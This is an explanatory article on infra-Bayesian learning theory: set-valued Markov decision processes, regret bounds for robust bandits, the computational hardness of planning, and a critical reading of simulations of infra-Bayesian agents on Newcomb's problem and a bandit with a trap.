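In a bandit, the learner faces the same choice in every round. A Markov decision process adds a state that the agent can see, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action. If each state and action instead lead to a credal set over next states, the result is a set-valued process, which Gelb calls a supra-MDP.

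*Crisp Supra-Decision Processes*, the fourth part of Gelb's sequence, uses a population of Sumatran tigers as an example. Each year, conservationists can pay for patrols against poachers or do nothing. With patrols, the population has a 6 per cent chance of dying out that year. Without them, the risk depends on how well the tigers' habitats connect, which is hard to measure and changes over time. The risk is 8 per cent at 50 per cent connectivity and 20 per cent at 25 per cent connectivity, so the model allows any value in that range. Over ten years, patrols give the tigers a 54 per cent chance of survival, while doing nothing guarantees only an 11 per cent chance.

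The risk may vary from year to year within its range and may depend on the whole history. Even so, when there are finitely many states and actions and the agent discounts future losses, some best policy depends only on the current state. For a fixed number of steps, an agent that knows the credal sets can find a best policy by working backwards from the last step, each time picking the action with the lowest total of present loss and worst expected future loss.

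Such a process can arise from an ordinary one by coarsening, which means treating several states as one. Suppose a full model of the tigers had separate states for good and poor connectivity, with extinction risks of 8 and 20 per cent. If the conservationists merge these into a single state, "extant", the risk from that state could be either number, or anything between them once mixtures are included. In general, the credal set of a merged state contains the next-state distributions of all the states merged into it, expressed in terms of the coarser states, along with their mixtures.

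The full process always satisfies the coarse model, so any limit on a policy's losses in the coarse model also holds in the full process. An agent can therefore leave out details it could never learn and still have a guarantee. This is a concrete way to do without realizability, but a very coarse model may allow such bad cases that its guarantee is of little use.

Robust Markov decision processes also have set-valued transitions, but most research on them solves a different problem. According to Appel and Kosoy, the learner usually trains in a simulator, and each credal set contains every distribution within a known distance of the simulator's prediction, so that the learned policy will still work if the real environment differs slightly from the simulator. An infra-Bayesian learner has to learn the sets from the real environment. Appel and Kosoy found one earlier work whose learner also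 trains in the real environment, but that learner already knows every set that contains more than one distribution.

### Learning set-valued processes as games

Appel and Kosoy applied their general theory to processes that restart after every *H* steps. They treat each such episode as one round, in which the learner's action is a whole policy for the episode and its observation is everything that happens. If there are *n* states, *k* actions and *T* episodes, and the reward in an episode is at most about 1, they obtain a regret proportional to

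*H* × √(*n*³*kT*)

apart from logarithmic factors. Possible hypotheses of this kind are too varied for a finite list to approximate. Appel and Kosoy therefore replace each one with a simpler stand-in, which recommends one action in each state and gives only a lower limit on how well that action will turn out. If the original hypothesis is true, so is the stand-in, and low regret under the stand-in implies low regret under the original.

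A set-valued process is equivalent to a zero-sum game in which one player chooses actions and the other chooses distributions from the credal sets. Yi Tian and colleagues had already studied such games in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, with several learning agents in mind. They showed that regret against the best fixed policy in hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of an episode, which is a strong reason to use the maximin value instead. Their bound on maximin regret is proportional to

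*H*² × (*nkT*²)^(1/3)

where one factor of *H* comes from allowing larger rewards. Appel and Kosoy's bound grows more slowly with *T* but faster with the number of states. After adjusting for the size of the rewards and ignoring constants, it becomes the lower of the two only when *T* exceeds *n*⁷*k*. With 10 states and 2 actions, this takes 20 million episodes.

Tian and colleagues' algorithm is also practical to run, while Appel and Kosoy's is not. Nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm can achieve √*T* in this setting. One efficient algorithm for zero-sum games does, but its learner sees the opponent's moves. Appel and Kosoy consider this unnatural for their purposes, since their opponent stands for the unpredictable parts of the world. For example, a conservationist sees whether the tigers survived the year, but not their risk of dying out.

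### Predictions that may be ambiguous

In all these problems, the reward determines how the learner handles what a hypothesis leaves unspecified. In a post about *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy argued that learning a model piece by piece shouldn't depend so strongly on the agent's goals, so she looked for a kind of partial model that would work without a reward function.

In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2026), the learner predicts one or more labels in each round. Each hypothesis gives a set of permitted labels. A prediction is correct if it includes the label that occurs and no label that the true hypothesis rules out, so the learner can't avoid mistakes just by naming every label. For instance, if the true hypothesis permits rain or snow tomorrow and it rains, "rain" and "rain or snow" are both correct, but "rain or sunshine" is a mistake.

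In ordinary online learning, where each hypothesis permits one label, the number of mistakes over *N* rounds stays below a fixed limit if the Littlestone dimension is finite and grows in proportion to *N* if it is infinite. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best learner. Kosoy introduced a second quantity, the ambiguous Littlestone dimension. If both dimensions are finite, the number of mistakes has a fixed limit. If only the ambiguous one is infinite, the number of mistakes grows roughly as √*N*, and if both are infinite, it grows as *N*. Ambiguity therefore adds an intermediate case in which the learner never stops making mistakes but makes them less and less often. These results cover only prediction, so they don't show how fast an agent learns to act.

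### Do the bounds cover predictors?

When Kosoy replied to the critic of the Nirvana trick, no algorithm had a good regret bound for models as general as counterfactual mugging requires. Later results on bandits and set-valued processes do not fill this gap. The regret bounds that *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers are for processes in which the agent sees the state and every credal set consists of complete probability distributions, but Gelb's model of a predictor has a hidden state and missing mass. Newcomb's problem is an exception, because it is equivalent to an ordinary bandit if the predictor foresees every action.

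Appel and Kosoy's framework does offer an indirect route, since an action in it can be a whole policy. Counterfactual mugging then becomes a bandit with two arms, "pay" and "refuse", each with a fixed distribution of payments. But this is the trial and error that Kosoy considers irrelevant. Regret grows as the square root of the product of *T* and the number of arms, so with the million or so policies of the earlier twenty-letter example, the learner needs about ten billion rounds to bring its average regret down to 0.01.

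A learner could do better only by using what it learns about one policy to predict the results of others. The fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient could in principle show when this is possible, but Appel and Kosoy worked out its size only for linear bandits and for processes with observable states. An efficient bound for hypotheses about predictors remains a conjecture.

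## How much computation learning takes

A regret bound limits how much reward a learner loses, but not how long it calculates before each choice. Suppose each arm is a setting of 60 on-off switches, and the learner finds the best arm by checking every setting. There are about 10¹⁸ settings, so a computer that checks a billion per second would need about 36 years for a single round.

The algorithms with the best regret bounds involve searches of this kind. Kosoy's IUCB has to find the most optimistic hypothesis that is still plausible, along with its best arm. Appel and Kosoy's Estimations to Decisions has to weigh every action, and in a decision process each action is a whole policy. Kosoy and Pathak found a class of robust bandits that a computer can learn in a reasonable time, and proved that no algorithm can do this for several slightly broader classes unless a widely held belief in computer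 science is false.

Their definition of "efficient" has two parts. The time needed to choose an arm must be at most polynomial in *T* and the length of the problem's description. Regret must be at most *T*^(1−α) times a polynomial in that length, for some fixed α above 0. The second part rules out a learner that pulls arms at random for 2⁶⁰ rounds (about a billion billion) and only then searches all the settings. Such a learner could satisfy the first part, because by then the search would take no longer than the game so far. Its average regret would still shrink to zero eventually, but only after all those random rounds.

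### Arms and outcomes in balls

In the efficient case, each arm *x* is a point in a ball and each outcome *y* is a point in another ball. The balls can have any number of dimensions. The reward is linear in *x* and *y*, and the learner knows the formula for it. A hypothesis is a set of linear equations

*Cy* + *Bx* + *d* = 0

that the expected outcome must satisfy when the learner plays *x*. The learner does not know the matrices *B* and *C* or the vector *d*. The adversary may choose any distribution whose expected outcome satisfies the equations. As in Kosoy's earlier work, the bounds get worse as *S* approaches zero, which means that the solutions barely graze the ball of outcomes.

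For example, let an arm be a dial setting *x* between −1 and 1, and an outcome a point (*u*, *v*) in a disc of radius 1. The reward is *u* + *v*/2. The true hypothesis is that the expected value of *u* is 0.6*x*, and the adversary controls *v*. At *x* = 1, *u* averages 0.6 and the adversary can push *v* down to −0.8, so the guaranteed reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Every other setting guarantees less, so *V*\* is 0.2. If the expected value of *u* were −0.6*x* instead, the best setting would be −1.

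### A learner that collects directions

Kosoy and Pathak's first learner combines the arm and the outcome into one vector *w* = (1, *x*, *y*). The equations hold exactly when *w* lies in a certain flat subspace through the origin. Without noise, every observation would give the learner a vector in this subspace, and it could simply collect them. Because outcomes vary by chance, the learner instead keeps an ellipsoid that is long in the directions it has seen and thin in all others. The ellipsoid contains every *w* for which

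*w*ᵀ*V*⁻¹*w* ≤ 1

where *V* is a matrix that the learner updates. The left-hand side, *p*(*x*, *y*), is a squared distance on the ellipsoid's own scale: 0 at the centre and 1 on the boundary. The learner divides the game into blocks of *n* rounds and proceeds as follows:

1. Start with a tiny ball of radius 1/√*n*.
2. For each arm, consider the outcomes that put *w* inside the ellipsoid. If some arm has no such outcomes, play that arm for the whole block. Otherwise, play the arm whose worst reward over these outcomes is highest.
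3. At the end of the block, average the outcomes. If the average lies inside the ellipsoid, change nothing. If it lies outside, add *ww*ᵀ to *V*, where *w* contains the average outcome. This stretches the ellipsoid far enough to include the new vector.

The adversary may change its distribution every round, but the equations are linear, so the average of the expected outcomes in a block satisfies them too.

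Suppose the learner with the dial first tries *x* = 1 and the adversary sets *v* to −0.8. Ignoring noise, the block average is (0.6, −0.8). The ellipsoid is now so thin that it covers almost no other setting, so the learner tries another, say *x* = −1, and sees (−0.6, −0.8). The ellipsoid then also contains all the points between these two vectors, so for each setting *x* the learner expects the outcome (0.6*x*, −0.8) and a reward of 0.6*x* − 0.4. It chooses *x* = 1 and earns 0.2 a round, which is *V*\*. The learner is slightly wrong about *x* = 0, where the adversary could push *v* down to −1, but this doesn't affect its reward because it doesn't play that setting.

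The learner is optimistic because it considers only outcomes similar to those it has seen, and the worst of these is usually better than the worst of all possible outcomes. Kosoy describes a classical algorithm for linear bandits, Confidence Ball, that also uses an ellipsoid. That ellipsoid contains the hypotheses that are still plausible, so it shrinks as the learner rules them out. The ellipsoid here grows because it contains the learner's experience.

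### Why blocks of T^(2/3) rounds

A block is informative if its average falls outside the ellipsoid. During such a block the learner may be playing a bad arm, so the block can cost up to about *n* in regret. But informative blocks are rare. Each one multiplies the determinant of *V* by 1 + *p*, which is more than 2, so the ellipsoid's volume grows by at least 41 per cent. The volume can't grow this way for long because the vectors *w* have limited length. If *w* has *q* coordinates, there are at most about

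*q* × (4 + 2 log₂ *n*)

informative blocks.

In any other block, the average outcome lies inside the ellipsoid, so the average reward is at least the worst case that the learner calculated for its arm. The learner chose the arm with the highest such value, and chance can make this value lower than *V*\* only by an amount proportional to 1/√*n*. Over *n* rounds, the block therefore costs about √*n*. There are at most *T*/*n* of these blocks, so apart from logarithmic factors the total regret is at most proportional to

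*n* + *T*/√*n*

Long blocks increase the regret from each informative block, and short ones leave too much noise in the averages. The two terms are equal when *n* = *T*^(2/3), and regret then grows as *T*^(2/3). A trillion rounds would be split into 10,000 blocks of 100 million rounds each. The dial has *q* = 4, so at most 229 of these blocks can be informative. A game of a million rounds would have only 100 blocks, fewer than the formula's limit of 123 informative ones, so the argument would give no regret guarantee.

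### Stopping early

The first learner wastes time, because it finishes every block even if the first few outcomes already show that something is wrong. Kosoy and Pathak's second learner can stop at any point. It gives each arm a score,

*U*(*x*) = min over all *y* of [reward(*x*, *y*) + λ*p*(*x*, *y*)]

and plays the arm with the highest score. An outcome outside the ellipsoid now counts, but with a penalty that grows with its squared distance from the centre.

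The score gives the learner a running estimate of its losses. With high probability, an outcome *y* can be worse than an arm's true guaranteed value by at most *c*√*p*(*x*, *y*), where *c* grows only logarithmically with *T*. Since λ*p* + *c*²/(4λ) is never smaller than *c*√*p*, every arm's score is at least its guaranteed value minus *c*²/(4λ). The highest score is therefore at least *V*\* − *c*²/(4λ). After *n* rounds with an average outcome *y*, the regret of the block so far is at most

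λ × *np*(*x*, *y*) + *n* × *c*²/(4λ)

The learner can calculate *np*(*x*, *y*) after every round, and it ends the block as soon as this reaches 1. A block lasts two rounds if *p* stays at 0.5, and 10,000 if it stays at 0.0001. The learner then adds *n* × *ww*ᵀ to *V*, so longer blocks, whose averages are more accurate, have more influence. It starts from a ball of radius 1, which is larger than the first learner's.

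Each finished block again at least doubles the determinant of *V*, so the number of blocks grows only as the logarithm of *T*. Each block adds at most about 4λ to the regret, and each round adds at most *c*²/(4λ). Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total regret is at most proportional to λ + *T*/λ. Setting λ to √*T* balances the two terms, so regret grows at most as √*T*.

No learner can do better than this by more than logarithmic factors, because these bandits include ordinary linear bandits, for which worst-case regret grows at least as fast as √*T*.

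The constants are large, however. For the dial, Kosoy and Pathak's full formula bounds regret below 0.01 per round only after more than 10¹⁶ rounds. Actual regret may be far lower, since the formula covers the worst possible adversary and the proof's allowances for noise are generous. But the paper reports no experiments, so it's hard to say how the learner would perform in practice.

Kosoy and Pathak say they proved the *T*^(2/3) bound and the hardness results mostly themselves, with some help from GPT models in finding literature. They then gave their notes to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which improved the bound to √*T*. They also had AI models draft the appendix proofs from their notes, over many rounds of revision. The proofs are written out in full, so readers can check them without trusting the AI, but the paper dates from October 2026, so few outsiders can have done so yet.

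### Turning two searches into one

Both learners still have to choose the best of infinitely many arms, and to score each arm they must find its worst outcome. This is a max-min problem. Kosoy and Pathak use duality to replace the inner minimum with a maximum, so that the two nested searches can be combined into one.

For the second learner, the idea is that a parabola is the highest of its tangent lines at every point. For a single number *w*, this means

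*w*² = max over *z* of (*zw* − *z*²/4)

For *w* = 3, the best *z* is 6, which gives 18 − 9 = 9. The penalty λ*p* is likewise a maximum, over a vector *z*, of expressions that are linear in the outcome. A minimax theorem allows the learner to swap the minimum over outcomes with this maximum. For a fixed *z*, the learner then only has to minimise a linear function over a ball, and the minimum has a simple formula. This leaves a single maximisation over *x* and *z* together.

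This problem is still not easy in general, because *x* and *z* multiply each other and a search that moves towards higher values may get stuck at a local maximum. But it has only six quadratic constraints, compared with nine in the first learner's problems, however many dimensions the arms and outcomes have. Daniel Bienstock proved in 2016 that a computer can solve such problems to any desired accuracy in polynomial time, as long as the number of constraints is fixed and one of them keeps the variables within bounds. An error of 1/*T* in the score adds at most 1 to the total regret. The second learner also solves this problem only once per block, which for the dial means at most about 160 times in a trillion rounds.

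### Small changes that make learning intractable

The efficient learner depends heavily on the balls being round. To prove this, Kosoy and Pathak first consider planning, which means finding the best arm when the true hypothesis is known. Anyone with an efficient learner could plan efficiently by running it against a simulated adversary that always picks the worst permitted outcome, then taking the arm from a randomly chosen round. Since the learner's average regret is low, this arm is probably close to the best. So if planning is hard, learning must be hard too.

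"Hard" here means NP-hard, so a fast method would also solve a large family of search problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. One of these is the maximum cut problem, which is to divide the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups.

Planning becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex, the shape made by all lists of probabilities that add up to 1. This case is natural because it arises whenever the learner sees one of finitely many results, such as a colour. In the proof, most of the results come in pairs, and the hypothesis fixes only the difference *t* between the two probabilities in each pair. The learner gets a coin if any of the paired results occurs. The adversary minimises this chance by giving one result in each pair a probability of zero, which leaves |*t*| for the other. An arm's guaranteed reward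 is then a sum of absolute values. To maximise it, the planner has to choose the sign of each difference, and *n* pairs allow 2ⁿ combinations. Each pair stands for a node of a network, and the signs divide the nodes into two groups.

A set of arms with many corners causes a similar problem. If the arms form a cube, an arm can assign each node of a network a number between −1 and 1. Kosoy and Pathak construct a hypothesis under which the guaranteed reward rises with the sum of (*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*)² over all links. The best arm is always a corner of the cube, where each number is −1 or 1, and the best corner gives a maximum cut of the network. A cube in *n* dimensions has only 2*n* faces but 2ⁿ corners. If the arms formed a ball, standard matrix methods could easily maximise the same sum. A simplex is also easy to handle, because it has few corners and the learner can treat each one as an arm of an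 ordinary adversarial bandit.

Even with balls for both arms and outcomes, planning becomes NP-hard if the matrix *C* may depend on the arm, because the equations can then build on each other. The first group makes some outcome coordinates proportional to the arm's coordinates, the second makes others proportional to products of two of them, and the third to products of three. The reward becomes a cubic function of the arm, and finding its maximum gives the size of the largest clique in a network, a group of nodes that are all linked to each other. The adversary can't influence the expected outcome in this construction, so the difficulty doesn't come from planning for the worst case. Kosoy's linear setting allows such equations, so her regret bound for IUCB covers problems that no algorithm can learn efficiently if, as is widely believed, NP-hard problems can't be solved efficiently.

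Learning can also be hard when planning is easy. Suppose the true hypothesis specifies a hidden group of ten people out of a hundred and guarantees only that they all know each other. In each round, the learner picks ten people and sees who knows whom among the whole hundred. Its reward is the share of pairs in its chosen group who know each other. A planner who knows the hidden group just picks it. But the adversary can show the learner the same network every round, so the learner gets no new information after the first round. To stop losing reward, it has to find ten people who all know each other among some 17 trillion possible groups, which is again the clique problem.

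These results show that a general efficient learner needs more than a fast planning method. Because they concern the worst case, they don't rule out algorithms that work well on most problems of these kinds, or on small ones.

### Planning with hidden states

The bandits that Kosoy and Pathak can learn efficiently are much simpler than Gelb's models of predictors, which have a hidden state. Hidden states make planning much harder even without Knightian uncertainty. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis compared the two cases in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987). If the agent can see the state, it can find an optimal policy in polynomial time. If it sees the state only partially, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. That class includes every problem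 in NP. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that an agent most likely can't carry out an optimal policy efficiently, even if its designers do any amount of computation in advance.

The standard method for such problems shows how quickly the work can grow. It works backwards from the last step and represents the value of each belief about the hidden state as the best of several linear functions. According to *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015), going back one step can turn *N* functions into

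number of actions × *N*^(number of observations)

With two actions and two observations, one function can become 2 after one step, then 8, 128, 32,768 and, after five steps, more than two billion. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several versions of the problem, efficient algorithms are unlikely to guarantee even a policy close to the best one.

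The supra-POMDPs in *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* include ordinary partially observable processes as a special case, so planning in them is at least as hard. Predictor problems could still be an easy subset, but a predictor can create a hard problem with simple rules. Suppose the agent receives one of twenty letters at random and answers yes or no. The predictor has a network in which each letter is a node. She picks a link at random and pays the agent if it would have answered the two linked letters differently. The best policy is a maximum cut of the network, so planning is NP-hard as the number of letters grows. The problem is also pseudocausal, because every letter has a chance of arriving, so any change in policy could be observed in the agent's answers.

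A functional or updateless decision theorist would face the same difficulty, because finding the best policy would require finding the same maximum cut. Standard problems such as Newcomb's are easy only because they have so few policies that a program can check them all almost instantly.

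## Simulations of an implemented agent

When a problem has only a few policies, a program can apply the infra-Bayesian decision rule by direct calculation. Aryal and colleagues wrote such a program, which they call the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. They ran it on a standard bandit, a bandit with uncertain odds, Newcomb's problem and a bandit with a trap. All four are "stateless", meaning the agent faces the same choice in every round.

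The project came out of SPAR, a three-month, part-time remote programme that pairs aspiring researchers with mentors. The project's twelve first authors worked under one mentor, Paul Rapoport. The resulting paper is for RLC's *Finding the Frame*, a one-day workshop in August 2026 on the conceptual foundations of reinforcement learning. According to RLC's *Reviewing Process*, reviews are double-blind, but the workshop also welcomes papers still under review elsewhere, so acceptance is a lighter check than journal publication.

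### What the program stores and computes

The program stores only the extreme a-measures, which are like the corners of a polygon. It leaves out padding and mixtures of other a-measures because they don't affect a lower expectation. If an arm pays with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, for example, the program needs only those two values to evaluate a single pull. The method works for sets with few corners, but a finite list could only approximate a disc, which has infinitely many.

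The program also needs a short description of the past. In a bandit whose arms have fixed odds, the order of the results doesn't matter, so it stores only the number of pulls *N* and the number of coins *R* for each arm. A distribution over an arm's possible odds is a list of probabilities *pᵢ* with weights *cᵢ*, and it gives any particular sequence of results the probability

sum of *cᵢ* × *pᵢ*^R × (1 − *pᵢ*)^(N−R)

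If the arm pays with probability 0.8 or 0.3, with equal weights, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.185 after one coin in two pulls. Adding a second coin to the sequence gives 0.0955, so the chance that the next pull pays is 0.0955/0.185, or about 0.52. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, and the program doesn't need to store a list of past results.

In each round, the agent does the following:

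1. It goes through a grid of candidate policies, such as "take the first action with probability 0, 0.1, 0.2" and so on. For each policy, it calculates the expected reward under every a-measure on its list and keeps the lowest.
2. It picks the policy with the highest of these values and draws an action from it. The environment receives both the action and the policy, so a simulated predictor can respond to the policy.
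3. It updates every a-measure on the list by the rule with scales and offsets, then renormalises.

The update is linear, so it turns mixtures of a-measures into mixtures of the updated ones. It therefore creates no new corners, and the program can update its list of corners without reconstructing the full set.

The grid of policies is manageable because the problems are stateless. With two actions and probabilities in steps of 0.1, there are eleven policies. If the agent could receive any of twenty letters and chose a probability for its reply to each, a grid with the same step size would contain 11²⁰ policies, or about 7 × 10²⁰.

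### A check against Bayes' rule

In the first experiment, Aryal and colleagues tested the code by giving a Bayesian agent and the infra-Bayesian agent the same grid of equally weighted hypotheses about a two-armed bandit. The infra-Bayesian agent held all the hypotheses in a single a-measure, so in theory its update should reduce to Bayes' rule. They ran both agents with the same random seeds on four bandits that differed in how much better the second arm was. The agents' regret and their probabilities of choosing the second arm were identical.

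This is good evidence that the offsets and the renormalisation cancel as they should. But the test uses only one a-measure, so it doesn't check how the program takes the minimum over several, which is what distinguishes an infra-Bayesian agent from a Bayesian one.

### Two arms with uncertain odds

In the second experiment, an unknown mechanism sets new odds for both arms each round. The agent knows only that arm 1 pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with one between 0.4 and 0.8. The lower expectations are 0.3 and 0.4, so the infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2. As with the owner who kept changing the odds, earlier results give it no reason to switch, even if arm 1 would have paid more every time.

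Regret is how much less an agent earns than it would have by always pulling the better arm. For an agent that always pulls arm 2, the worst case is that arm 1 pays with probability 0.7 and arm 2 with probability 0.4, which gives a regret of 0.3 per round. For an agent that always pulls arm 1, the worst case is that arm 1 pays with probability 0.3 and arm 2 with probability 0.8, which gives a regret of 0.5 per round. Aryal and colleagues simulated each agent's worst case in a single run and found, as this arithmetic implies, that the infra-Bayesian agent had less regret.

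The Bayesian agents in this comparison had unusual priors. Each was certain that the odds were at one corner of the allowed range, for example exactly 0.7 and 0.4, so it couldn't learn from experience. Even so, only an agent certain of (0.7, 0.4) would pull arm 1. An agent certain of (0.3, 0.4), (0.3, 0.8) or (0.7, 0.8) would pull arm 2, just as the infra-Bayesian agent does. The paper acknowledges that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the whole range would also pull arm 2, because the average odds are 0.5 for arm 1 and 0.6 for arm 2.

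These ranges can't distinguish the maximin rule from its alternatives, because arm 2 has the better worst case, average and best case. The rules would disagree if arm 1's reward probability lay between 0.2 and 0.9 and arm 2's between 0.4 and 0.6. The maximin agent would still pull arm 2, whose probability is at least 0.4, while a Bayesian with a uniform prior would pull arm 1, whose probability averages 0.55. The maximin agent would have the higher worst-case regret, 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 per round against 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The maximin rule guarantees the highest worst-case reward, but it gave the lowest worst-case regret in the experiment only because of the ranges chosen.

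A standard algorithm for adversarial bandits would be a more demanding comparison. It chooses arms partly at random so that the mechanism can't predict its choices. Its average reward would approach at least 0.4 per round, because arm 2 never yields less than that on average. If the odds stayed at 0.7 and 0.4, the algorithm would learn to pull arm 1 and eventually average close to 0.7, while the infra-Bayesian agent would continue to average 0.4.

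### Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor

In the third experiment, the transparent box holds 1, and the opaque box holds 10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only that box. The possible rewards are

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 10 | 0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 11 | 1 |

The agent takes one box with probability *p*. The predictor knows *p* and has an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1. She forecasts one box with probability

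*q* = *p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

This equals α if the agent always takes one box and 1 − α if it never does. At α = 0.5 she is guessing. The agent receives the 10 with probability *q* and the extra 1 with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected reward is

10*q* + (1 − *p*) = 11 − 10α + *p*(20α − 11)

The reward rises with *p* if 20α is greater than 11, which means α is above 0.55. The best policy is then always to take one box, for an expected reward of 10α. If α is below 0.55, the best policy is always to take both, for 11 − 10α. The two policies are equal at 0.55. With an accuracy of 0.9, one box is worth 9 and two boxes are worth 2. The threshold depends on the sizes of the prizes, and would be 0.5005 with the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000.

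The simulated agent chose the better policy on both sides of the threshold, and its average reward over 1,000 episodes matched the calculation. A learner that compares actions would have done much worse with an accurate predictor. At any fixed *p*, taking both boxes gives 1 more reward than taking one, so by the theorem of Bell and colleagues, such a learner can settle only on taking both. With a perfect predictor, it would then get 1 per round instead of 10.

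However, the infra-Bayesian agent didn't have to learn anything. Aryal and colleagues built the table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy into the agent's world model, and observations don't change that model. The theory in *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, by contrast, concerns an agent that faces the problem repeatedly and has to learn how to act.

The maximin rule also does not affect this result. The agent knows the rewards and the accuracy, so each policy has only one expected reward, and taking the minimum does not change it. The agent takes one box because it compares whole policies, and a Bayesian program with the same information and grid would also take one box.

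The abstract also says that the agent outperforms "classical decision theory agents". This is true of causal agents, which take both boxes, although the paper argues this rather than simulating it. Evidential agents take one box above the same threshold and earn the same reward. The paper argues that the infra-Bayesian agent takes one box "for the correct reason", while an evidential agent misunderstands the causal structure and can go wrong in similar problems. The simulation can't test this, because the two agents would behave identically in it. XOR blackmail or counterfactual mugging could distinguish them, but the paper doesn't simulate either.

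According to Aryal and colleagues, the same approach also finds the best policy in the coordination game and in both the symmetric and asymmetric versions of Death in Damascus. In the asymmetric version, the best policy is to choose Aleppo with probability 2/3, which a grid in steps of a tenth doesn't contain. The nearest grid value, 0.7, would earn 6.65, slightly less than the best policy's 6.67.

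### A bandit with a trap

Only the fourth experiment has an agent that both learns and has Knightian uncertainty. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world may be safe or risky. In a risky world, each pull of the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The 0.3 arm is the same in both kinds of world.

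All the agents start by giving each arm an equal chance of being the better one, and update this from experience. The Bayesian agents also assign a probability to the world being risky. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky, so it values each action by how it does in whichever kind of world is worse for it. This agent and the "greedy" Bayesian agent always take the action that looks best for the current round. Another Bayesian agent uses Thompson sampling, which means it picks a hypothesis at random and acts on it.

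Aryal and colleagues report regret relative to an agent that knows the true world. "Catastrophes" in the table appears to mean the share of runs with at least one reward of −1,000.

| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Prior probability of risk | Catastrophes | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
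| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 0.01 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When nearly all worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does exactly as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. But its median regret is about a hundred times that of the greedy Bayesian with the right prior when nearly all worlds are safe.

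The paper doesn't state the length of a run or the chance of a catastrophe, but both can be inferred from the results. In a safe world, each pull of the poorer arm costs 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The infra-Bayesian agent's regret there reaches 40, which is the cost of 100 such pulls. In a risky world, if each pull of the trapped arm has a catastrophe chance *c*, it costs

0.3 − (0.7 − 1,000*c*) = 1,000*c* − 0.4

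With *c* = 0.01 this is 9.6, the median regret in the first two rows, and 100 such pulls give 960, the highest figure in the table. An agent that keeps pulling the trapped arm until its first catastrophe, for up to 100 rounds, has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63 per cent chance of suffering one, which is close to the 65 per cent of runs in which the misinformed greedy Bayesian did. So a run probably has 100 pulls and *c* is probably 0.01, though both values are inferred.

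### Why the cautious agents agree

These inferred values make it possible to work out why the agents behaved as they did. Let π be the probability that a given arm is the better one. Leaving aside the offsets, the expected reward of pulling it is

in a safe world: 0.3 + 0.4π

in a risky world: 0.3 − 9.6π

The infra-Bayesian agent uses the second value because it is lower, so it prefers the arm that is less likely to be the better one. If its first pull pays a coin, it switches to the other arm. In the median run in mostly risky worlds, it pulls the trapped arm only once.

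A greedy Bayesian that gives the risky world a probability *a* values the arm at

0.3 + (0.4 − 10*a*)π

and therefore avoids the arm that seems better whenever *a* is above 0.04. A prior of 0.99 is far more than it needs. If it simply gave safe and risky worlds equal weight, it would start out just as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent. The Bayesian that failed had a prior of 0.01 in a setting where 99 per cent of worlds were risky.

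The same caution leads to high regret in safe worlds. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 39.6 corresponds to pulling the poorer arm in 99 of 100 rounds. More rounds wouldn't help, because the agent could learn that the world is safe only by pulling the arm it avoids, so it would keep losing 0.4 per round.

Avoiding catastrophes doesn't make up for this loss if they are as rare as the Bayesian believes. With a 1 per cent chance of a risky world, the well-informed Bayesian would lose about 600 in roughly one run out of a hundred, which adds about 6 to its average regret. The infra-Bayesian agent loses nearly 40 in almost every run. Its caution is worthwhile only if risky worlds are more common, or if a reward of −1,000 understates how bad a catastrophe is.

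### Weights, lists and missing rivals

According to the paper's title, infra-Bayesian agents outperform classical reinforcement learning in worst-case robustness. They did outperform the Bayesian agents whose priors were badly wrong. But in both bandits with Knightian uncertainty, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would have chosen as cautiously. The results support the narrower claim that a designer who uses the maximin rule doesn't have to decide how likely the risky worlds are, and so can't underestimate their probability.

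The designer must still choose which worlds go on the list. If the list in the trap bandit contained only safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent would pull the better arm, as the misinformed Bayesian did. A longer list can cause the same behaviour. Suppose the designer also includes worlds in which the *poorer* arm has the trap. Once the agent knows which arm is which, the worst case is 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 for the better arm and 0.3 − 10 = −9.7 for the poorer one. The maximin agent therefore prefers the better arm, even if that arm has the trap.

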